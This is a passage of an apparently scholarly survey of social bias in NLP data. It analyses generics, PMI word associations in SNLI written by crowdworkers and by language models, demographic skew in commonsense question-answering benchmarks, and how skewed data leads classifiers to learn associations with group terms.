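This objection in some ways strengthens the case that such statements do harm. In experiments by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people were told what percentage of an unfamiliar kind of animal had some property. They often accepted the generic statement that the animals have the property even when only 50%, 30% or 10% did, especially if the property was dangerous. But people who heard only the generic often guessed that almost all of the animals had the property. A generic based on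 weak evidence can therefore lead people to a sweeping belief. For example, someone who has met a few dishonest lawyers may feel entitled to write that lawyers are dishonest, and a reader may then conclude that nearly all of them are.

The effect is likely to be smaller for lawyers than for invented animals, since people's estimates are more realistic when they know the group. But some of it remains even for familiar groups. People know that about as many ducks are female as lay eggs, but if they hear that Quacky is a duck, they are more willing to agree that Quacky lays eggs than that Quacky is female.

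People accept the generic statement "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1% of ticks do, perhaps because the disease is dangerous. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie suggests that generics linking Muslims to terrorism work similarly, in that a few striking cases lead people to assume that the whole group shares a dangerous nature. Unlike the generalization about ticks, which is a useful warning, the one about Muslims rests on a false belief about what members of the group have in common.

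The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that a generic can be objectionable even if most of the group fits it. If most women in some society defer to men, "Women are submissive" would still suggest that women are submissive by nature, when the cause may be how that society treats them. Experiments support her point about how people interpret such sentences. After hearing generics about an invented social group, adults and preschool children tended to believe that its members shared some deep nature, even when the members differed in race, gender and age.

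Knowledge bases do little to counter these inferences. *Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) points out that they rarely list exceptions to their generics. For example, an entry about dishonest lawyers usually appears without one about honest lawyers. The paper's system generated about 19,000 specific cases for some 650 generics, including cases that fit the generic and exceptions, such as penguins for "birds can fly."

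### Polarized statements that aren't biased

The philosophical arguments concern what a generic leads people to believe about a group, but the two classifiers measure only whether a statement is favorable. Many unfavorable statements are accurate and fair. For example, "cervical cancer" is one of the phrases with negative sentiment for "female," but a knowledge base that left out the connection between women and cervical cancer would be worse for women.

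Some negative generics help the group they describe. The philosopher Katherine Ritchie defends sentences such as "Blacks face economic, legal, and social discrimination," arguing that generics are especially suited to describing injustice built into a society. VADER would very likely label this sentence negative because of the word "discrimination," and it would then count as prejudice against Black people in the overgeneralization rate.

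The positive rate also doesn't separate harmless praise from stereotypes. "Firefighters save lives" is favorable and true, and seems to harm no one, but it counts the same as the claim that women are naturally caring, which is a stereotype.

Many stereotypes aren't obviously positive or negative. "Women do the housework" contains no emotional word and shows no contempt, so both classifiers might well label it neutral. A knowledge base full of such statements could therefore have an overgeneralization rate of zero.

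In a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From*, Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) used sentiment and regard again but described them more cautiously, as "proxy measures of bias." They also looked for keywords that were unusually common for particular groups, and compared different types of relation. A keyword search can find a link between women and housework even if every sentence about it is neutral.

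## Which words accompany each group in SNLI, written by people and by language models

*Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* (Rudinger, May and Van Durme, 2017) looked for words that appear unusually often alongside group terms in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 sentence pairs based on photo captions. It found clear gender stereotypes and weaker signs of racial ones. When two other researchers later gave the same writing task to language models, the gender stereotypes remained, but the models mentioned race much less often.

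### One caption, three sentences

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To collect examples, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) took captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 30,000 photos with five captions each. About 2,500 crowd workers saw the captions but not the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example, with the sentences "There are animals outdoors," "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch."

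SNLI labels these sentences entailment, neutral and contradiction. "Neutral" here means undecided and has nothing to do with polarity.

The sentence that might be true reveals the most about the worker, because it has to add something the caption leaves open, while a true sentence can restate part of the caption. The dog caption doesn't mention a stick, but most people know that dogs chase them. When a caption is about people, workers add what they believe about people. One caption described Muslim worshipers marching toward Mecca, and a worker wrote that the Muslims were terrorists.

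False sentences can also contain stereotypes. For a caption about an African American man looking at meat hanging outside a building, a worker wrote that a Black man was in jail. The label correctly marks the sentence as false, but the worker could have written any other false statement.

### How pointwise mutual information works

Rudinger and colleagues ranked the accompanying words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts:

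PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x and y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

P(x) is the share of sentences with the word x, and P(x and y) is the share with both x and y. If the words are unrelated, the score is 0. Each additional point, or bit, means they occur together twice as often relative to chance.

PMI favors rare words. If a group term appears in 10% of sentences (50,000 of 500,000), then by chance about 10% of the sentences with any other word should also contain it.

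| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the word | 4 | 10,000 |
| Of these, sentences with the group term | 3 | 3,000 |
| Number expected by chance | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| Actual number divided by expected number | 7.5 | 3 |
| PMI | 2.9 bits | 1.6 bits |

The rare word ranks higher because of three sentences, although the common word appears with the group term in 2,000 more sentences than chance predicts. If one of those three sentences had been about someone else, the rare word's score would have fallen to 2.3. A word that appears only once in the collection, in a sentence with the group term, gets the highest possible score, 3.3.

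Some rare words will score high by chance. A word that appears four times has about a 0.4% chance of appearing with the group term at least three of those times, so this would happen to about 37 of every 10,000 such words.

Even when the counts are reliable, a rare pairing can score higher than a common one. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) lists the things that people drink in news text. "Martinis" scores 12.6 bits and "water" only 7.2, although people drink water 43 times in the text and martinis three times. Water comes up in many other contexts, while martinis are rarely mentioned except when someone drinks them.

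The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* describes two ways to lower the scores that PMI gives rare words: adding a small constant to every count, or adjusting the formula so that rare words have a higher expected count. Rudinger and colleagues instead left out words that accompanied a group term fewer than five times, a cutoff that would exclude the rare word in the table.

They also used a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how poorly the counts fit the assumption that two words are unrelated. For the rare word, the test gives a p-value of about 0.002. That would be convincing for a single pair but not for the strongest of thousands, so they applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold the more pairs are tested. With 10,000 pairs, the strongest would need a p-value of at most one in a million to be significant at the 1% level. The paper misprints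 the test's formula, but Rudinger and May say in their code notes that the results use the correct one.

### The words that people wrote

Rudinger and colleagues published word lists for 34 group terms: ten for gender, six for age and 18 for race, ethnicity or nationality. Some terms combine two attributes, such as "Asian woman." They wanted to know what the workers had added, so they looked for the group term in the caption and the accompanying words in the worker's sentence, and their code skips any word already in the caption.

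This filter evidently removes only exact repeats, since the list for "women" includes "woman" and "womens." "Knits" is the top word for "old woman," but some of the captions for that group may already have mentioned knitting.

The lists include words whether or not they passed the significance test. Only 23 of the 50 words in the main gender lists passed. Those that failed include "receptionist" and "widow," both listed for "woman," and all five words listed for "man."

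A second set of lists separates the three kinds of sentence. The table shows the words that passed the test, without misspellings or near-synonyms of the group term:

| Term in the caption | Definitely true | Might be true | Definitely false |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | scarves, smile | actresses, gossip, gossiping, husbands, nuns, bridesmaids | bikinis, dresses, men |
| men | cowboys, workers, computers | thieves, reminisce, engineers | motel |
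| girls | cheerleaders, dance | fifteen, slumber, gymnasts, cheerleading, cheerleaders, bikinis, sisters, daughters, selfies, teenage | boys, dolls |
| boys | four, fighting, play | skip, sons, brothers, twins, trunks, league, recess | girls, sisters, homework, beds |

Rudinger and colleagues thought the stereotypes were especially strong in the sentences that might be true, and the lists for women and girls support this. But they judged this by reading the lists and did not measure how strong the stereotypes were. They also saw "husbands" as a sign that workers defined women by their relation to men. Family words are common for boys too, but no word for a wife or girlfriend passed the test for men.

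These lists compare each group with all the captions, so a word can rank high for both women and men. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) proposes a PMI-based measure that compares two groups directly. If "cooking" appeared in 3% of sentences about women and 1% of those about men, the measure would be the logarithm of 3, the ratio of the two percentages. It also has a confidence interval, and would be a better way to test whether workers wrote differently about women and men.

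For age, the significant words include "grandmother" and "scarf" for "old woman," "grandfather" for "old man," "salon" for "young woman" and "skate" for "young man." "Ferret" is also significant and is the top word for "old man." SNLI has almost 20 sentences per photo and more than 200 per worker, so one unusual photo, or one worker with a favorite phrase, could produce such a result. The test can't detect this because it treats all sentences as independent.

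The racial lists have fewer clear stereotypes. "Rice," "shrimp" and "cooks" are significantly associated with "Asian man," "cooking" with "Indian woman," and "pots" and "village" with "African." Many of the other words name a different race or nationality, because workers often made a false sentence by changing the person's race. Rudinger and colleagues warn that racial stereotypes may look weaker only because fewer captions mention race.

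### False, demeaning or visible in the photo

"Rice" is significantly associated with "Asian man" and "pancakes" with "white man," but only the first association is a familiar stereotype. PMI doesn't measure that difference, or the difference between an insult such as "gossip" and a harmless word such as "smile."

PMI also can't show whether a pairing comes from the worker or the photo. If Flickr30k has many photos of women at weddings, workers have good reason to write about bridesmaids, even when the caption doesn't use that word.

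The captions have biases of their own. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) discusses a photo of a young woman and a bald man with crossed arms. One caption describes a worker "being scolded by her boss," although nothing in the photo shows who is in charge. An SNLI crowdworker who received that caption would have to treat the man's authority as a fact.

Caption writers also mention race unevenly. Van Miltenburg looked at photos with "baby" in a caption and searched for phrases such as "Asian baby." Captions mentioned race for five of 504 white babies, three of 66 Asian babies and four of 36 Black babies. The numbers are small, but they fit the habit of mentioning race only when it differs from an assumed default. A search of SNLI for "white woman" therefore misses most of the white women in the photos.

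The photos can sometimes show whether the workers' guesses were true. For *e-SNLI-VE*, Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) showed new workers the photos with sentences from SNLI's validation and test sets that might be true. About 62% of the sentences were still undecided, 21% were false and 17% were true, so when the photo settled the matter, the guess was right a little less than half the time. *e-ViL* (2021) found a similar share of settled cases, about 39%, in a sample of 535. Neither paper gives separate figures for each group, so it is unknown whether guesses about women, for example, were wrong more often than guesses about men.

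### The same task for language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to four language models: GPT-4, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and PaLM 2. The models wrote sentences for a third of the captions in SNLI's training set. Proebsting and Poliak then checked 300 sentences from each source and agreed with the label for 94% of GPT-4's, 90% of Llama's, 84% of Mistral's and 93% of those written by people. They dropped PaLM 2, which scored 77%. Each of the remaining datasets has 133,629 training pairs, as does the part of SNLI they used for comparison.

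They also used PMI, but with a minimum of three co-occurrences instead of five, which would let in the rare word from the earlier example. For their main gender lists, they looked for the group term in the new sentence instead of the caption. With these changes and less text, their SNLI lists for "woman," "women," "man" and "men" share no words with those of Rudinger and colleagues. The choice of method evidently strongly affects which words appear. The absence of "gossip" from the models' lists therefore proves nothing, since it is missing from the new SNLI lists too.

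The table gives the significant words in the new lists. Each source has four lists of ten words, so the maximum is 40.

| Written by | With "woman" or "women" | With "man" or "men" | Significant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | mascara, makeup, applies, knits, knitting, cakes, talking | compete, suits | 9 |
| GPT-4 | bikini, dress, dresses, heels, ballroom, oven, cookies, baking, mall, shopping, yoga, relaxing, picnic, sunbathing, dancing | shaving, beard, frowning, suit, suits, tie, mowing, football, basketball, gym, skyscraper | 26 |
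| Llama 2 | makeup, applying, nails, mirror, lap, arms, knitting, sunbathing, flower, tea, clothing | shaving, beard, guitar, golf, stadium, walks, football, basketball, field, games, video, playing | 24 |
| Mistral | cradling, baby, flower, Japanese, traditional, her | boxing, sparring, fighting, suits, basketball, diving, swinging, his | 14 |

A few words accompany the same group in both the human-written and model-written sentences, including "makeup" and "knitting" in Llama's and "suits" in GPT-4's and Mistral's. More often, the theme stayed the same but the word changed. "Mascara" and "cakes" no longer accompany women, but "nails" does in Llama's sentences and "cookies" does in GPT-4's. New associations include babies with women in Mistral's sentences and basketball with men in all three models' sentences. Some pairings, such as beards with men, are hardly stereotypes.

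All three models have more significant words than the people do. This doesn't prove that their stereotypes are stronger, because the models also repeat phrases, which makes it easier for a word to pass the test. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a dataset with about 44,500 false sentences. SNLI's workers had guidelines against reusing a sentence for many captions, but the models handled each caption separately, without access to their earlier sentences. The models' sentences are so repetitive that a classifier can often guess the label without seeing the caption.

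A few words also suggest less traditional roles. When the caption mentioned a woman, "scientist" was among the top words in Llama's and Mistral's true sentences, and "businesswoman" was among the top words in GPT-4's possible ones. None of these results was significant, and some of the captions may have described a woman in a laboratory or an office.

GPT-4's false sentences are more traditional. For captions about women, the top words include "men," "suits," "meeting" and "business." GPT-4 apparently often made the sentences false by replacing the women with men, or their activity with office work.

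The words associated with age are mostly synonyms and opposites. Captions with "old" led to "elderly" in true sentences and "young" in false ones. GPT-4 also associated "old" with "grandmother" and "grandson," much as people had associated old women with grandmothers.

For race, the new lists consist mainly of words such as "is" and "the." In SNLI's true sentences, the list for "Chinese" contains only "is," which suggests that no other word reached the minimum of three. Such short lists can't show that a stereotype is absent. One association with food remains in Llama's true sentences, where "dining" is significant for "Asians." The models don't seem to share people's habit of changing a person's race to make a sentence false. For "Asian," people's top words in false sentences include "American," "white" and "Black," while the models' lists don't name another race.

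### Does replacing the crowd workers help?

On this evidence, using models doesn't remove the gender skew and may make it more uniform. Each model's tendencies affect the whole dataset, while the habits of 2,500 people vary. Models write fewer sentences that mention race, which leaves fewer places where racial stereotypes can appear but also makes racial groups less visible. Proebsting and Poliak didn't count slurs or open insults, which probably became rarer because developers train chat models to avoid them.

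Other comparisons of people and models give mixed results. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) used networks of associated words to measure how strongly gender terms lead to stereotypical adjectives. The networks from people, Llama 3, Claude Haiku and Mistral all showed gender stereotypes, and the one from people showed the strongest.

*Marked Personas* (2023) found the opposite in descriptions of Black and white people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than human writers did. The models used only words from these lists that sound positive, while the human writers used a wider range. Replacing human writers with models could therefore improve a dataset's score on a measure of negative statements while adding stereotypes.

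The three models in the SNLI comparison date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt, so current models or other prompts might give different results. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) tested 16 recent models on how strongly they associate physical descriptions with women or men. These models still only partly matched people's ratings, and systematically distorted them.

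A new model-written dataset therefore needs its own audit. Zhang and colleagues left auditing their model-written sentences to future work, and urged users to check the dataset for social bias before building it into anything people will use.

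## Who appears in commonsense question sets

Many multiple-choice questions that test common sense mention people. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) looked up the names in 20 test sets, five of which test common sense, to find each person's gender, occupation, religion and location. They found that CommonsenseQA mentions men far more often than women, and a separate word count supports this. Their results on occupation and religion are less reliable, because the software probably matched many invented characters to famous people by mistake.

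### From a name to a gender

Kraft and colleagues chose 30 popular benchmarks for question answering and reading comprehension in September 2024. Twenty were among the most cited in an online catalogue, and the other ten appeared most often in reports on 40 leading language models. Seven of the 30 test common sense:

- CommonsenseQA and Social IQa ask about everyday concepts and social situations.
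- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular falsehoods. One asks where the city of Bielefeld is, and an expected wrong answer is that it does not exist.
- COPA asks about causes and effects, and PIQA about physical objects.
- WinoGrande asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

In one example from *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, and the question is which of them had less time to get ready for school.

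Some benchmarks link to Wikipedia articles, which makes it easy to identify the people they mention. The commonsense sets have no such links, so Kraft and colleagues used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches each one to a database entry, in this case in Wikidata. For the question about Bielefeld, the linker finds the city's entry, which includes its coordinates. A person's entry may include gender, occupation, religion, citizenship and place of birth.

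The table shows how much information this produced. The Social IQa row comes from an earlier draft of the study, and the published version omits that dataset. Neither version includes an analysis of the questions in PIQA.

| Set | Linked entities | Gender entries | Occupation entries | Religion entries | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 208 | 33 | 25 | 8 | 26 |
| WinoGrande | 799 | 477 | 356 | 63 | 56 |
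| HellaSwag | 3,618 | 309 | 270 | 106 | 417 |
| TruthfulQA | 644 | 62 | 59 | 107 | 289 |
| COPA | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Social IQa (draft only) | 2,142 | 1,755 | 1,531 | 147 | 76 |

The linker misses people without names. One COPA item begins with a man dropping to the floor, but "the man" has no Wikidata entry of his own, so COPA has no gender entries. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions in its public validation set but only 309 gender entries. If Kraft and colleagues used that set, their gender ratio for HellaSwag is based on at most about 3% of the questions.

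The linker also makes many mistakes. To check it, the first author listed the correct Wikidata entries for 50 random items from each benchmark. The linker found 87% of these entries, but only 63% of the links it made were correct. These figures combine all the benchmarks, so the success rate could be much lower on sets about invented people.

### More men than women in CommonsenseQA

WinoGrande and HellaSwag had the most even gender ratios of the benchmarks with more than 30 gender entries. Benchmarks drawn from Wikipedia had many more men than women. Hardly any entries in any set were for people who are neither male nor female.

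In CommonsenseQA, the linker found 28 male entities and five female ones. That is 85% male, but with only 33 entities the underlying share could be from about 70% to 93%, even if every link is correct. Kraft and colleagues therefore also searched the questions for gendered words, and found 179 questions with "he," "man" or "his," and 49 with "she," "woman," "her" or "hers."

The male list leaves out "him," although the female list includes "her," which can correspond to either "his" or "him." Adding "him" could only increase the male count, so the omission cannot explain the gap. Both lists also leave out words such as "boy," "girl," "husband" and "mother," which could change the ratio in either direction. The search must have matched whole words, since "he" is also part of "the," which appears in many questions.

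The gender gap in CommonsenseQA is the best-supported demographic result for any of the commonsense sets, because two different methods found a gap in the same direction and the word count doesn't depend on the linker. Kraft and colleagues note that the question writers often chose a man when gender didn't affect the answer. For example, one question is about a man working on a sculpture and could just as well have been about a woman. Since ten people wrote more than 85% of CommonsenseQA, much of the gap could come from the habits of a few writers.

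The set could have equal numbers of questions about women and men and still contain stereotypes. In the example Kraft and colleagues give of a question about a woman, she is washing clothes. Two examples can't show whether the set usually gives women and men different activities, but a search for words that accompany each gender, like the one done on SNLI, could.

### Invented people with famous careers

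Kraft and colleagues also compared the most common occupations of the men and women they found. WinoGrande is the only commonsense set in the published comparison, which required at least 300 occupation entries. These are its ten most common occupations for each gender:

| Women in WinoGrande | Men in WinoGrande |
|---|---|
| actor | American football player |
| writer | student |
| model | composer |
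| singer | businessperson |
| politician | entrepreneur |
| student | ice hockey player |
| beauty pageant contestant | racing driver |
| voice actor | bass guitarist |
| secretary | television presenter |
| poet | soccer player |

The lists fit a stereotype, with women in entertainment and men in sports, but the linker probably matched the names of WinoGrande's characters to celebrities and used the celebrities' occupations. Most of the characters are identified only by a first name, and nothing in the sentence about Robert and Samuel suggests that either plays ice hockey.

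The draft figures for Social IQa make this explanation more likely. Its characters are also invented. Sap and colleagues' examples include Tracy pressing against Austin in a small elevator and Jordan telling Tracy a secret. But the linker found 1,531 occupation entries there, more than four times as many as in WinoGrande, and identified 893 entities as humans and 365 as fictional humans. Everyday characters like these have no Wikidata entries, so the linker must have made most of its matches to someone else. This is still an inference, because the totals don't show which person or character the linker chose for each name.

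The published version of the study excludes benchmarks whose content is unsuitable for linking to Wikidata, which may be why Social IQa is missing. It keeps WinoGrande, whose content is also unsuitable, so WinoGrande's occupation lists are better evidence of which celebrities share its characters' names than of the jobs in its sentences.

Linking errors affect gender less, at least in WinoGrande, because a linker that confuses one Robert with another will almost certainly still record a man. In Social IQa, many names in the published examples are used for both women and men, including Alex, Jordan, Robin and Sydney. In one question, Alex spills the food "she" has just prepared, and a link to a famous male Alex would record the wrong gender. Another question refers to Sydney as "they," so the linker could assign a gender that the question leaves open.

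Counting the first names themselves would avoid the problem. Official records of baby names could show how often parents give each name to girls and to boys, and names common for both, such as Alex, could form a separate group. The count would still miss unnamed characters, so it would have to be combined with a search for words such as "she" and "man."

### Religion and place

Kraft and colleagues report that Christianity or Catholicism is among the three most common religion labels in 14 of 15 benchmarks. Only 13 benchmarks in the published version have enough religion entries to qualify, and the statement holds for all of them. The 15 evidently comes from the draft, which also included Social IQa and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, so one of those two must be the exception.

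Three of the 13 are commonsense sets:

| Set | Three most common religion labels |
|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Christianity, Judaism, Episcopal Church |
| HellaSwag | Christianity, Catholicism, Judaism |
| TruthfulQA | Christianity, Catholicism, Judaism |

CommonsenseQA has only eight religion entries, too few to include.

A question can have a religion entry without being about religion. A question about a physicist's discovery, for example, would count as Christian if Wikidata lists the physicist as a Christian. TruthfulQA has 107 religion entries but only 62 gender entries, so either some of the religions belong to countries and organizations or some people have more than one religion listed. The religions in WinoGrande are probably those of celebrities who share its characters' names.

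A place in the top three is also a poor measure of a religion's share. Wikidata has separate labels for Christianity, Catholicism, the Catholic Church, Anglicanism and many other branches. This gives Christian labels more chances to reach the top three but divides the Christian total among them. Adding up the counts for all the Christian labels would show Christianity's share more clearly.

Kraft and colleagues assume that every group should have an equal share, since none of the benchmark papers stated or justified a different target. Christianity is the world's largest religion, so it would be near the top even in a set that matched the world's population. Population doesn't as easily explain why Hinduism and Buddhism, which have hundreds of millions of followers each, are missing from the top three in all three commonsense sets.

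Most of the mapped locations are in North America and Western Europe. CommonsenseQA had too few locations to map. Kraft and colleagues give percentages for only two benchmarks, both outside the commonsense group. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% of the location names were the United States and 9% were the United Kingdom. In StrategyQA, the figures were 31% and 15%.

The coordinates are probably more reliable than the location names, which include birthplaces and countries of citizenship. WinoGrande produced 809 location names but only 56 coordinates, so most of its location names probably come from the entries of misidentified people. Coordinates can also be wrong, since Sydney, Austin and Jordan are both places and first names.

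The sets may still lean toward the West, regardless of what the linker does. The names in the WinoGrande examples include Robert, Samuel, William and Jason, all common in English-speaking countries. If the whole set is like this, the linker's results could be right about a Western lean, but for the wrong reason.

### What the papers disclose about the writers

Kraft and colleagues also read the 30 papers that introduced the benchmarks to find out who had written and labeled the questions. People did some of this work for 29 of the benchmarks. Seventeen of those papers give no demographic information about these people, and none of the 30 reports their age, gender or ethnicity. Four mention where the workers came from or were hired, in each case the United States, Canada or North America generally.

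None of the seven commonsense papers describes the workers' backgrounds. Some give selection criteria, but these concern only the quality of people's work or their availability. Some of the workers for COPA and TruthfulQA were co-authors or colleagues. For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues required workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to have an approval rate of 99% and at least 5,000 approved tasks. The Social IQa paper gives no selection criteria.

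This secrecy, whether or not deliberate, prevented Kraft and colleagues from testing one of their main ideas, that the people in the questions resemble the people who write them. They could only compare the content with the authors' institutions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle contributed to 13 of the 30 papers, and researchers at the University of Washington to eight. WinoGrande and Social IQa both come from these two institutions and have two authors in common, so they may also be designed in similar ways.

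Two thirds of the 30 papers use the word "diverse" or "diversity" to describe topics, wording or types of question, but never the people in the questions or the people who wrote them. Only three papers clearly discuss social bias in their data. One is the paper on WinoGrande. The documentation for QuAC, a set of conversations about Wikipedia articles, warns of a possible bias toward famous men. The paper on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, notes that its question writers tended to call scientists "he."

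### What WinoGrande's makers did about gender

Sakaguchi and colleagues took two steps involving gender when they built WinoGrande, but they designed neither to balance the number of women and men. Kraft and colleagues therefore give WinoGrande too much credit when they describe it as the only benchmark whose paper reports measuring and reducing social bias.

First, they told workers to use two people of the same gender in each sentence about people. This keeps the questions difficult, because if the sentence about Robert and Samuel were about Robert and Mary, "he" would give away the answer. The rule also prevents a model from answering correctly by assuming, say, that the stronger of two people is the man. But workers could have followed the rule by writing only about pairs of men, so the even ratio that Kraft and colleagues found must have some other cause.

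Second, they tested a trained model for gender bias with Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about people in various occupations. Its creators include Rudinger and Van Durme, who had earlier audited SNLI. The test compares a model's accuracy at interpreting pronouns that match an occupation's majority gender with its accuracy on pronouns that do not. A model that associates doctors only with men would do worse on a sentence in which the doctor is "she."

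Sakaguchi and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on WinoGrande, and separately on DPR, an older set of similar problems written by 30 students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Trained on | "She," majority-female job | "She," majority-male job | "He," majority-male job | "He," majority-female job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 97.5 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| DPR | 98.3 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.8 |

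The model's accuracy differed by 0.8 points for each pronoun after training on WinoGrande, and by 1.6 and 0.9 points after training on DPR. Sakaguchi and colleagues concluded that the gender gap was smaller with WinoGrande. However, all the percentages in the table are consistent with groups of 120 sentences, in which one sentence changes accuracy by 0.8 points. If the groups were that size, WinoGrande's advantage over DPR is a difference of one sentence about a woman.

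Both versions did far better than an older rule-based system, whose accuracy for "she" fell by 28.3 points when the pronoun didn't match the majority. But Sakaguchi and colleagues give no Winogender result for RoBERTa without either kind of training, so the low bias can't be attributed to WinoGrande. The test also doesn't measure how many women and men appear in the set. Kraft and colleagues treat its result as consistent with their even gender ratio, but a model could pass Winogender after training on sentences that are mostly about men.

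One version of WinoGrande is called "debiased" because a program removed questions that a model could answer from superficial patterns. The name does not refer to bias about social groups. In one removed pair of sentences, William can climb only beginner walls and Jason climbs advanced ones, and the reader must decide who is weak in one sentence and who is strong in the other. A model can match "weak" to the person described less favorably without understanding climbing.

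### What a skewed test can hide

If a test has few questions about a group, a model can do badly on those questions and still get a high overall score. Suppose a test has 900 questions about men and 100 about women. Model A answers 92% of the questions about men correctly but only 60% of those about women. Model B answers 88% of both correctly. Model A gets the higher overall score, 88.8% to 88%.

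| | Questions about men | Questions about women | Overall score | Score if women and men had equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 60% | 88.8% | 76% |
| Model B | 88% | 88% | 88.0% | 88% |

Model A wins on the skewed test, although it gets two in five questions about women wrong. Separate scores for each group would reveal this, but only if each group has enough questions. CommonsenseQA has 49 questions that contain a female word. On those questions, the measured accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 80% would have a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so a ten-point difference between women and men could easily be due to chance.

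A model can also gain points on a skewed test by relying on stereotypes. If 90 of 100 sentences about surgeons use "he," a model that assumes every surgeon is a man will be right about gender 90% of the time. The assumption raises its score only when gender helps determine the answer. Gender doesn't help in the CommonsenseQA question about the sculptor, and WinoGrande's rule about same-gender pairs is meant to keep it from helping. Hidden errors are the more likely problem in these two sets.

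Kraft and colleagues also warn that the skew can affect training, because many benchmarks include training questions. WinoGrande has about 41,000 and Social IQa about 33,000. They analyzed papers and questions but didn't measure how any model behaves. Other researchers have tested a Social IQa model by putting different names into the dataset's questions.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether scores on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA predict performance on eight other tasks that require everyday reasoning. They used 23 models with downloadable weights, from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Scores on the four sets consistently helped predict results on only two of the tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about whether events are physically plausible. No correlation remained statistically significant after they adjusted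 for model size, model family and performance on tests of other abilities, but 23 models are too few to rule one out.

Gevers and Daelemans compared each question set with a revised version in which researchers, in one case including Gevers and Daelemans, had removed or reworded questions. In three of the four cases, the models ranked in much the same order on both versions, even though the revised HellaSwag kept only about 1,500 of 10,000 questions. Gevers and Daelemans did not count who appears in the questions, but adding questions about neglected groups to correct the skew might likewise leave the rankings almost unchanged. Stable rankings would not mean that the models treat all groups equally well, so a more balanced test would still need to report a separate score for each group.

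## How uneven data becomes a learned association

A classifier trained on labeled statements can learn to associate a word with a label if the word is more common under that label than another. If the word is a group term, the classifier may classify the same predicate differently depending on which group it describes. This happens when the statements about a group are unusually negative or positive. Giving every group the same number of statements solves only the separate problem of having too few statements about a group.

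### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 statements, of which 100 are negative and 900 are not. Three of its group terms have these counts:

| Group term | Statements | Negative | Share negative | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 10% | 1 |
| B | 40 | 12 | 30% | 3.86 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 50% | 9 |

The likelihood ratio compares how common a term is in negative statements with how common it is in the others:

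likelihood ratio = (share of negative statements with the term) / (share of other statements with the term)

Term B appears in 12 of the 100 negative statements (12%) and 28 of the 900 others (about 3.1%), a ratio of 3.86. Term A appears in 40% of both groups, a ratio of 1, so a statement that mentions A is no more or less likely to be negative than one that doesn't.

A naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest kinds, starts with the overall odds that a statement is negative and multiplies them by the ratio for each word in the statement. It is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within each label.

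If the other words in a sentence give it a 30% chance of being negative, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Mentioning A leaves the odds unchanged, but mentioning B raises them to 0.43 × 3.86 = 1.65, a probability of 62%. Replacing A with B therefore changes the label to negative, although the rest of the sentence is identical. With C, the probability would be 79%.

The same arithmetic can apply to far more complex models. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) prove that naming a group shifts a model's log-odds by the logarithm of the group's likelihood ratio. This holds only approximately for real models, because the proof assumes that the model has learned the training data's probabilities perfectly and that the group and the rest of the text are independent within each label.

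### How strong the evidence for each link is

Term C has the highest likelihood ratio, but it comes from only four statements. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-statistic that takes the number of examples into account:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

In this formula, n is the number of statements with the word, p is the share of them that have a certain label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label are unrelated. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ by assuming that all labels are equally common, so it is one half for two labels and one third for SNLI's three. In the worked example, that assumption would link almost every word to "not negative," because 90% of the statements have that label. The overall negative share, 10%, is a better baseline for this example and gives a z of 0 for A, 4.2 for B and 2.7 for C.

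The evidence is therefore stronger for B than for C, although PMI would rank C first. Even 2.7 overstates the evidence for C, because the formula uses an approximation that needs a large n. An exact calculation shows that a group whose true rate of negative statements is 10% would have at least two negative statements out of four about 5% of the time, but at least 12 out of 40 only about once in 2,600 times. A basic naive Bayes classifier ignores this difference and uses C's ratio of 9 as if it were reliable.

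### Should a single word ever predict the label?

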